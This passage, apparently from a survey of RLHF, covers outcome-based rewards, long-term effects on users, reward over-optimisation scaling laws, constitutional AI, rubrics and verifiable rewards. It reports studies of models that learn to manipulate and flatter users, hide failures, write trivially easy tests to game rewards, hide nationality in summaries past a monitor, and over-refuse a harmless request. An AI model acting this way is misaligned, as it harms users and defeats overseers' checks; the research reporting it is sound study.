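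The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| Training feedback | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

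People rated the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so a developer could not have used immediate ratings of this kind to decide which one to release.

Hindsight looks especially valuable in the shop example, though, because customers couldn't check anything the chatbot told them. A paid rater with the feature list would have caught the false claims without any simulation. The outcome is also unusually easy to simulate, since it comes directly from that list. Nobody has a similar list for what happens when a tired employee asks for a transfer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for situations that unfold over many stages.

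### What happens to users afterwards

People act on chatbots' advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, and the figure stayed above 60% when the stakes were high. The advice was rarely unsafe, but the people who received it had no better well-being than the control group. The trial covered only one conversation per person, so it can't show the effects of heavy use.

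Users can also approve of responses that work against their later interests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to express their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not reliably discourage such responses.

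In about 50 cases, users had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant wrote or coached. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me." A later rating would have caught these cases. In about 50 others, users had adopted false beliefs that the assistant confirmed. Some acted on those beliefs and were harmed as a result, yet most users still held the belief and expressed no regret. If asked again a month later, they might have given another thumbs-up.

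Evidence on long-term use is thinner. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The study adjusts for dropouts, but it is observational, and people may turn to chatbots because their friendships are fading. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of daily ChatGPT conversation for 28 days. It reports that the conversations changed whom people preferred to turn to for support, even when they hadn't chosen to use AI.

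In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) conclude from research of this kind that developers should train for users' long-term well-being. They also cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. They don't claim that short-term rewards are the only cause of such harms, and they say that nobody yet knows how to turn long-term evidence into a training objective.

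### The case for short episodes

The simplest reason to keep the reward close to the response is that later effects take far more time and people to measure. A rater can compare two answers in minutes. Suppose instead that a developer waits a month and asks users whether they feel better, and that a better style of career advice raises the share who do from 50% to 52%. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 10,000 users for each style, and the result wouldn't show which sentence had helped. Holidays, illnesses and new managers could also affect how users felt by the end of the month. Denton and colleagues also describe this difficulty with attribution, and add that methods like diaries and repeated surveys don't scale well.

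A developer would also have to decide what counts as a good life for the user, which can easily become paternalism. Denton and colleagues recount how recommender platforms that had optimised for clicks began to optimise for long-term value, but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. A long-term reward based on a bad measure may well be worse than a short-term one, since a chatbot rewarded for a user's return next month would be rewarded for encouraging dependence.

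The more serious objection is that a long horizon can reward a model for changing the user. If the reward depends on what somebody does or feels later, the model can earn it by steering that person towards a state in which they are easily satisfied. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the user acted on the assistant's advice before rating the rest of the conversation. The assistant learned to nudge users towards choices that would raise their later ratings, even when those choices were bad for them. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic.

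In other settings, the models learned to flatter users or hide failures. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour, the assistant learned to recognise those users from clues in the conversation and behaved well with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change. Adding ordinary safety data to training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, and filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in another.

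These results are stronger evidence against training on user feedback than against training over long horizons. The harm arose in episodes of only one or two turns, and the GPT-4o update suggests that thumbs-up data can cause problems without a longer horizon. When Williams and colleagues tried episodes of up to ten steps, training was unstable and the models became no more harmful. They expect better methods for long-horizon training to make manipulation more effective, which is reasonable, but their experiments don't establish it.

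### A short episode with a judge who looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, separate two things that a "longer horizon" usually combines: how far ahead the judge looks, and how far ahead training looks for reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise

reward now + expected later rewards

whereas their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, adjusts it to raise

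reward now + the judge's approval

Approval is the judge's forecast of how useful the action will be. A step that sets up later steps can still earn reward, but only if the judge can see why it would help.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a training method called MONA on tasks where an early step can corrupt a later reward. In one task, a version of Gemini wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded when it passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so it earned a high measured reward for poor programs. Training with MONA gave a lower measured reward but better programs. Both methods used the same reward for each step and differed only in that MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the reward that came afterwards.

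In another task, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the wording of the summary, and a monitor did not detect this, but with MONA the model did not learn to convey it.

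Farquhar and colleagues openly disagree with the remedy in *RLHS*. When they based approval on a simulated outcome, by letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the hidden signals returned. Showing the judge outcomes stops an assistant from gaining by distorting the judge's forecast, but it again rewards anything that produces a good-looking outcome, including tricks nobody understands. They rank ways to construct approval, and judge that letting the AI play out its own plan in a simulator gives up most of the protection. CollabLLM scores responses in nearly this way.

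MONA and hindsight address different faults. Hindsight is meant to correct sycophancy, where a single response earns undeserved approval, and MONA does nothing about that. A model trained with MONA also can't learn a good strategy if the judge fails to foresee its merit. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks developers could still detect and correct. Removing an incentive from training also doesn't guarantee what the trained model will pursue.

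For the career example, a rater's foresight may be enough. A developer could keep one-response episodes and ask raters to score each response on how likely it is to lead to a suitable answer, perhaps after showing them a few typical replies. An experienced rater can predict that asking "bored or exhausted?" will help. Predicting whether advice to request a transfer will work out is much harder, and the people in Balepur and colleagues' study could barely tell which of two short plans would help them with a maths problem.

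## What happens when training pushes the score too far?

A reward model can still be useful if it makes mistakes on only a few of the responses it scores. Training makes these mistakes more common, because a mistakenly high score increases the policy's reward as much as a real improvement does. Past some point, the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

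### Mistakes that exist before any optimisation

In the worst mistake Bai and colleagues found, their reward models scored a fluent but wrong account of US presidential elections far above an honest "I don't know". The account was presented as the result of a Google search and named a government website. It gave the number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as 250; the correct numbers are 538 and 270. In their other confident mistakes on the same test, the reward models also scored a polished, subtly wrong answer above an honest but unhelpful one. No policy had been trained to find these weaknesses, but a policy that happened to produce this style of answer in training would have earned reward for it.

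A small amount of bad data from one field can also make a reward model misjudge responses in other fields. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained two leading public reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses from either medicine or finance, with the labels reversed so that harmful advice counted as better than sound advice. Before this training, one of the models, built on Llama, had never scored the harmful response higher in 799 test pairs. After the medical training it did so in 86.0% of pairs from seven other fields, such as law and home safety, and after the financial training in 97.3%.

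The reversal was much weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The model chose the harmful answer 16.9% of the time after medical training and 36.9% after financial training. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. That copy chose harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs, so the harmful labels caused most of the reversal, but narrow training did some damage even with harmless labels.

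Ordinary raters don't reverse every label, so the experiment is more relevant to sabotage or corrupted data than to everyday rating errors. But it shows that a standard test may reveal little of the damage. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the Llama-based model's score fell only from 83.8 to about 79, which was still higher than the score of the untouched version of the other reward model.

### What optimisation adds

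The most direct way to detect over-optimisation is to have people compare the policy at different points in its training, which is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues also devised a cheaper test. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to raise the score from one model and used the other model only to check the policy.

The scores from the two reward models rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the held-out one did. Some of the later gain must therefore have come from quirks in the half of the data used to build the training reward model. However, the test can miss errors that both reward models learned, such as giving higher scores to responses with invented links.

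For much of the training, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change to the policy. Let ε be the size of the change. Then

reward gain ≈ a × ε

KL divergence ≈ b × ε²

for some constants a and b. The reward changes in proportion to ε because nobody had optimised the starting policy for this reward, so some changes improve it straight away. The KL divergence is at its minimum at the start, where its curve is flat, which leaves no term in ε, only one in ε². Eliminating ε gives

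reward gain ≈ (a / √b) × √KL

Quadrupling the divergence should therefore double the gain. The results for the three answers to the career prompt are close to this. Halving the KL coefficient from 1 to 0.5 raised the optimal policy's divergence from 0.25 to 1.11, a factor of about 4.4. Its gain in average reward over the reference model rose from 0.46 to 1.03, a little more than double.

Bai and colleagues guessed that this line might be an upper limit on the reward a policy can earn at a given divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves such a limit for a simplified model in which response quality is normally distributed.

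### Where the true reward peaks

The square-root relation describes the reward model's own score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the quality that the score is meant to track. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised for a smaller model's score and checked the results with the gold model.

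They did this using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from ordinary sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which is right. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher and the gold model scored much lower. Single prompts are erratic, but averaged over many of them, the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the averages well:

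best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The numbers α and β come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off.

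Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is β × exp(α/β − 1).

For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented, but they match the finding that reinforcement learning needs more divergence for the same gain and eventually peaks higher.

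| KL divergence | d | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 5 | – | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |

Best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples. The table leaves out its later values because a divergence of 25 would take about 200 billion samples. The reinforcement learning curve is fairly flat around its peak, so training to a divergence of 100 instead of 55 loses only 0.09. Further training loses more, and the entire gain is gone at a divergence of about 400.

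Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways a score can differ from true quality, and two matter most here. If the score is true quality plus random error, choosing high scores partly means choosing responses whose error happened to raise their score. When quality and error are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average. This slows improvement but can't reverse it. A decline requires a different kind of error, which appears as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer responses higher keeps doing so even when extra length no longer helps. The researchers think this second kind of error mostly explains β.

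The gold model's scores are also imperfect. With 30,000 samples, the small model's top-scoring answer to the riddle was a pothole that damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored this above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

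### What later work has revised

The 2022 experiments found no neat rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

At first the divergence K limits the gain, which reproduces the square-root relation. Once K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the comparisons hold no more information to exploit, and further divergence only risks over-optimisation. The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M only from 2.8 to 3.6.

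The rule closely fitted the peak gains in tests where a 70-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the raters, but for the smallest reward models a plain log M fitted about as well. The tests used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the optimal policy. Nobody has yet tested the rule with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

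DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, had a similar error, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is the right one. Correcting the training objective for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

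Reward models that reason in words before giving a verdict are vulnerable too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that had received extra training reached 803 Elo points on the study's gold measure, then fell to 501. At the same training step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge scored 542. Stopping at the right time therefore mattered more than giving the judge extra training. When the judge answered without reasoning first, the extra training remained an advantage throughout.

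### How well the remedies work

Collecting fresh comparisons has the best evidence, since Bai and colleagues tested it with human judges. About once a week, they had crowdworkers choose between responses from their latest policies, added these choices to the data, and trained new reward models and policies. The new data covered the high-scoring responses that the earlier data lacked. Because training tends to make a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

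They then ran a controlled comparison to rule out the effects of extra data and better settings. They trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the early assistant. They trained the other policy's reward model on the same number of comparisons, split equally among responses from the early assistant, responses an earlier reward model had selected, and responses from policies trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

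The formula of Gao and colleagues suggests why this works. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and every round starts afresh with the same α and β, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example above, one round that covers a distance of 10 gains 1.39, while four rounds of 2.5 gain 1.04 each, or 4.17 in total. This forecast rests on strong assumptions and can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Fresh comparisons also don't correct errors that the raters keep making.

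Larger reward models also help. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning. Because β sits inside an exponential, small reductions in it have large effects. Cutting it from 0.2 to 0.18 in the example nearly doubles the divergence at the peak, from 55 to 106, and raises the peak by about a quarter. Larger reward models were also more robust in Anthropic's split-data test.

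It is less clear that using a larger policy helps. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, lists it among the solutions, arguing that a bigger model can raise its reward while staying closer to its starting point. But when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting point, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both policies.

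An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and treats the scores as less reliable when the models disagree. This should catch errors that only one model makes, but not errors that all the models learned from the same data. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

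Lowering uncertain scores sometimes helps only very slightly. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a single reward model that produces a range of scores for each response, and they lowered the average score when the range was wide. When the reward model picked the best of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions, this adjustment raised its accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8%.

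The KL penalty helped least in the 2022 experiments. It let the policy earn a higher score from the small reward model at a given divergence, but didn't improve the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping training early. These measurements don't support Lambert's claim that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

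Early stopping takes no extra resources in itself, but the developer has to know when to stop. The developer can't tell from the training reward, which keeps rising after the model's actual quality has peaked. A held-out reward model gives some warning, and human comparisons give a better one. A single stopping point may also be wrong for part of the objective, as when Anthropic's early policies were over-optimised for harmlessness but still under-optimised for helpfulness.

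### The objective mismatch argument

Even if training stops when the policy is at its peak, the result may not be what the developer wanted. Lambert and Calandra (2023) argue in *The Alignment Ceiling* that RLHF has a deeper problem, which they call objective mismatch. The term comes from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program learns to predict its surroundings and uses those predictions to choose actions. The most accurate predictor overall doesn't always lead to the best actions.

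In RLHF, they say, developers train the reward model to agree with recorded choices, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and judge the finished model by benchmarks or user preferences. These are three separate numerical goals, and nothing in the mathematics links success at one to success at the next. Developers nevertheless tend to assume that a rising reward means an improving model, that their evaluations cover how people will use it, and that a network trained to classify pairs of responses is a suitable target for optimisation.

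Lambert and Calandra think the link between the reward model and the final evaluation is central to the problem, and they point out that reward models get many held-out choices wrong. They add that developers use extra computing power to look for stable runs in which reward keeps increasing, which makes mismatch more likely. In their view, the link between policy training and evaluation contributes least to the problem but is the easiest place to see it.

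One example in the 2023 paper is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. Lambert later wrote that it is inaccurate to blame such refusals on the training method alone, because the developers' data guidelines also set the balance between safety and other aims. This makes the example weaker evidence than it seems. The paper reports no experiments of its own, but research on reward model benchmarks has since tested part of its argument.

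### What benchmark scores predict

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench, which measures agreement with labelled pairs, tended to produce worse results after RLHF. How well a reward model trains a policy therefore depends on more than that agreement.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. The best model tested scored 84.1 overall. It scored 98.4 at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7 at spotting unsafe ones, but 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

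The table gives scores from Wang and colleagues and from *Skill-RM* (2026). RM-Bench and JudgeBench use pairs of responses, so random guessing would score 50 on them, compared with about 25 on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model or judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
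| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

Style misleads the newer Skywork models much less often. RM-Bench's hard cases pair a plain correct answer with a wrong one that has more detail and formatting, much like the election example. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters chose correctly in only 42.1% of these cases, which is worse than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table's last row chose correctly in 86.5%, and a version trained on more data reached 93.5%. The model in the last row is also the one whose preferences Puri and Prakash reversed with 1,000 pairs.

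A reward model's benchmark score predicts its success in some uses better than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and the quality of the picks correlated with the models' RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. When they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, very poor reward models gave poor results, but models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

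Compatibility between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers, when the reward model was built from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a successful reward model instead of downloading the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found a similar pattern among versions of a single judge saved at different points in its training. The version that judged fixed test pairs most accurately did not necessarily train the best policy.

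## How much of the objective do human ratings still set?

Human comparisons supplied almost all of the reward for InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistants. Developers have since added rewards from language models that apply written principles or checklists, and from programs that test whether an answer is correct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still use people's preferences. But when they described how they trained GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, they didn't give the weight of each source, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the objective human ratings set.

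### What the developers disclose

When OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update in May 2025, it gave an unusually full list of reward signals: correctness, helpfulness, fit with the Model Spec, safety, users' approval, "and so on". It mostly didn't say where the signals come from. For example, a person, a language model or a program could judge correctness. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings clearly came from users, but OpenAI didn't describe the "primary reward signal" that they had weakened.

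Human ratings also affect which model OpenAI releases, as the A/B tests of that update showed. Even a model trained without human ratings would have had to win people's approval at this stage.

Anthropic's descriptions of its training have become less specific. In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic named both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and listed paid contractors and users who had opted in among its sources of data. In the training summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that September, it named neither method and said only that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should think and behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the summary for the next version.

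Anthropic's September card still describes crowdworkers improving the models through "preference selection", but gives no details of how their choices enter training. Claude also uses its constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so the model now does at least some of the ranking that human raters once did.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data, reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving, and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". The card doesn't define the critic. For the earlier Gemini 2.5, it was a language model instructed to grade responses against a rubric, used alongside a reward model trained on human preferences. Google also uses human-preference data for Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download.

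### Constitutional AI

The best-documented way to replace human raters with a model is constitutional AI. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human judgements of harm. Their group at Anthropic had earlier trained an assistant that could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. They attributed this to the crowdworkers' choices, which had rewarded evasion.

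They wanted an assistant closer to the "hostage negotiator", one that would be more useful than an evasive assistant and would show why it refused a request. Their method has two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only for helpfulness answers a request meant to draw out a harmful response. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticise and rewrite its answer. The rewritten answer calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and warns that it may be illegal. The model repeats the criticism and rewriting up to four times, each time with instructions drawn at random from 16 principles. The researchers then train a fresh language model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

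The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised the response without criticizing it first. The researchers kept the criticism step because it might show some of the model's reasoning.

The second stage resembles ordinary RLHF, except that a language model makes the harmlessness comparisons. It reads a conversation, two possible responses and one of 16 principles for choosing between them. Under one principle, it chooses the response that is less harmful and more like what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. A reward model is then trained on these choices.

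The judge gives a probability for each response instead of a vote. The best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41 points and 99% to a gap of 4.6. Training on these probabilities worked much better than training on only the winner, which would treat a 60% preference the same as a 99% one.

When the judge reasoned in words first, it usually picked one response and gave a probability near 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues then limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which capped the target gap at 0.41 points. Without a limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

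The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than models of similar helpfulness trained on human ratings. But the comparison favoured the new method. The crowdworkers in the final tests had instructions to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, while the people whose ratings trained the other models did not. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the change in instructions, and a fairer test would have given those earlier raters the new instruction too.

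A model's instructions were much easier to change, though. Too much training made the assistant harsh or led it to add stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative questions. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This is over-optimisation again, with an AI judge supplying the reward. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusing responses, which seemed to help. With human raters, they would have had to collect new comparisons.

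People still set much of the objective. Crowdworkers made all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, while the model made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, or about 57% of the total. The model that revised the answers had learned helpfulness from human ratings. The researchers also wrote the judge's principles and worked examples. They chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should write them in future.

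Bai and colleagues favour written principles partly for transparency, since anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of comparisons jointly reward. This transparency is useful but limited, because the principles leave open what a wise or friendly person would say about abortion or a failing marriage, and the AI judge has to fill that in from its training. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that handing more decisions to AI could make those decisions harder to see.

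### Rules and rubrics

A rubric gives the judge less freedom by breaking the overall judgement into separate criteria. A language model checks each one, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. The table shows how two answers to the career prompt score on an invented rubric. Answer A is accurate but vague, while Answer B is specific but contains a made-up statistic.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
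|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five ideas | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Says how to start on each idea | 2 | No | Yes |
| Invents no facts | 3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 4 | 3 |

If the developer lowers the weight on invented facts from 3 to 1, answer B wins by 3 points to 2. Somebody has to choose that trade-off explicitly, and anyone who can see the rubric can object to it.

The rubric doesn't reward anything it omits. In this example, a kind answer and a cold one earn the same score, so the score would do nothing to preserve kindness during training. A policy can also satisfy a criterion in a useless way, for instance by ending every idea with "start by making a plan".

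OpenAI used this approach for safety in its rule-based rewards. When the model should refuse a request, the rules might require a brief apology and no judgemental language. A language model estimated whether a response met each rule, and OpenAI added the result to the score from a reward model trained for helpfulness. The later safe-completion method also grades responses against a written policy.

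People decide what goes into a rubric, unless they use a model for that too. They also need to check the grader, which can score a criterion incorrectly, as happened in the rubric-based attempt to reduce sycophancy.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can set the reward without a judge's opinion. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. Developers call these verifiable rewards.

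In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, contrasted them with RLHF. In remarks that Willison (2024) quotes, he called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores what raters seem to like, not whether a problem has been solved. He added that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards on a language model "in an open domain, at scale". He thought this was because open-ended tasks have no equivalent of winning a game. His examples were summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python.

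Much of this soon became outdated. A month later OpenAI released o1, having used large-scale reinforcement learning to train it to reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, an open-weight model. Its reinforcement learning stage used no human ratings and instead rewarded correct answers and a required format. During this training, the model's score on a hard maths competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, this kind of training was a standard part of making a general assistant.

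Translating Java code to Python, one of Karpathy's four examples, now looks straightforward to check, because a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. A person or a model still has to judge whether a joke is funny. For such tasks, developers have scaled up training with rubrics and AI judges, which Karpathy might well have called a vibe check too.

Verifiable rewards are most valuable where raters can't see errors. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and raters can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Right and wrong answers get the same average score, so the optimal policy is still right 20% of the time. If a program instead gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then with β = 0.5 the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of exp(2), or 7.39, and the optimal policy is right 65% of the time.

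The score also has a meaningful zero, unlike one learned from comparisons, so a program can give two wrong answers the same failing score. But the policy learns nothing from a problem it never solves. GRPO, for example, compares several answers to the same prompt, and if they all fail, the comparison doesn't favour any of them.

A program that scores answers rewards only what it checks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, and its reward didn't penalize either fault because neither made an answer wrong. To make the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added demonstrations and a reward for keeping to one language. It then ran a last round of reinforcement learning that combined rewards for checkable answers with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

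Human judgement therefore still shapes the choice of problems, the reference answers and the tests. If the tests are weak, training can produce wrong answers that pass them, as in the programming experiments by Wen and colleagues and by the MONA researchers.

### How well AI judges agree with people

An AI judge can replace human raters without changing the objective much only if it would make similar choices. Bai and colleagues tested this on 221 pairs of responses that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked, and language models picked the higher-ranked response well over 90% of the time. The researchers then wrote 217 harder pairs, some of which paired an evasive response with a harmless and helpful one. On all 438 pairs, the larger models did considerably better when they reasoned before answering, and their accuracy came close to that of reward models trained on several hundred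 thousand human comparisons.

This measures agreement with Anthropic's researchers, who disliked evasion, and the crowdworkers might have ranked some of the pairs differently.

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges when they tested DPO. People choosing between DPO's and PPO's summaries agreed with each other 65% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them 67% or 70% of the time, depending on the wording of its instructions. When the instructions simply asked for the better summary, GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did, and it chose DPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked for concision, it chose DPO's 54% of the time, closer to the 58% for people.

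So the version that agreed with people slightly more often on single pairs matched them less closely on which method was better. Even when agreement on single pairs looks reassuring, the remaining disagreements can all lean in the same direction, and training responds to that bias.

Like people, AI judges can favour length and polish over substance, and a judge trained on human ratings may learn from them to reward flattery. But a single model tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation, so fewer of its errors cancel out than those of many different raters. Bai and colleagues got more robust scores by drawing on 16 principles than by using one. Varying the instructions in this way helps somewhat, but it can't remove an error that the judge makes under every principle.

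AI judges also have advantages that their rate of agreement with human raters doesn't measure. For example, they can read a long document in full when a hurried rater would skim it. When raters are wrong, a judge that always agrees with them is a worse source of reward than one that judges correctly.

### Which signal decides

Even a published list of weights would not show how much human ratings matter, because a signal affects training only if its score differs between the policy's responses to the same prompt. Suppose a developer adds up three signals: a correctness check with a weight of 3, a reward model trained on human preferences with a weight of 1, and a safety grade with a weight of 5. The table gives invented figures for the largest weighted difference in each signal between typical responses.

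| Prompt | Correctness check | Human preferences | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maths problem | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| How to break into a locked car | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

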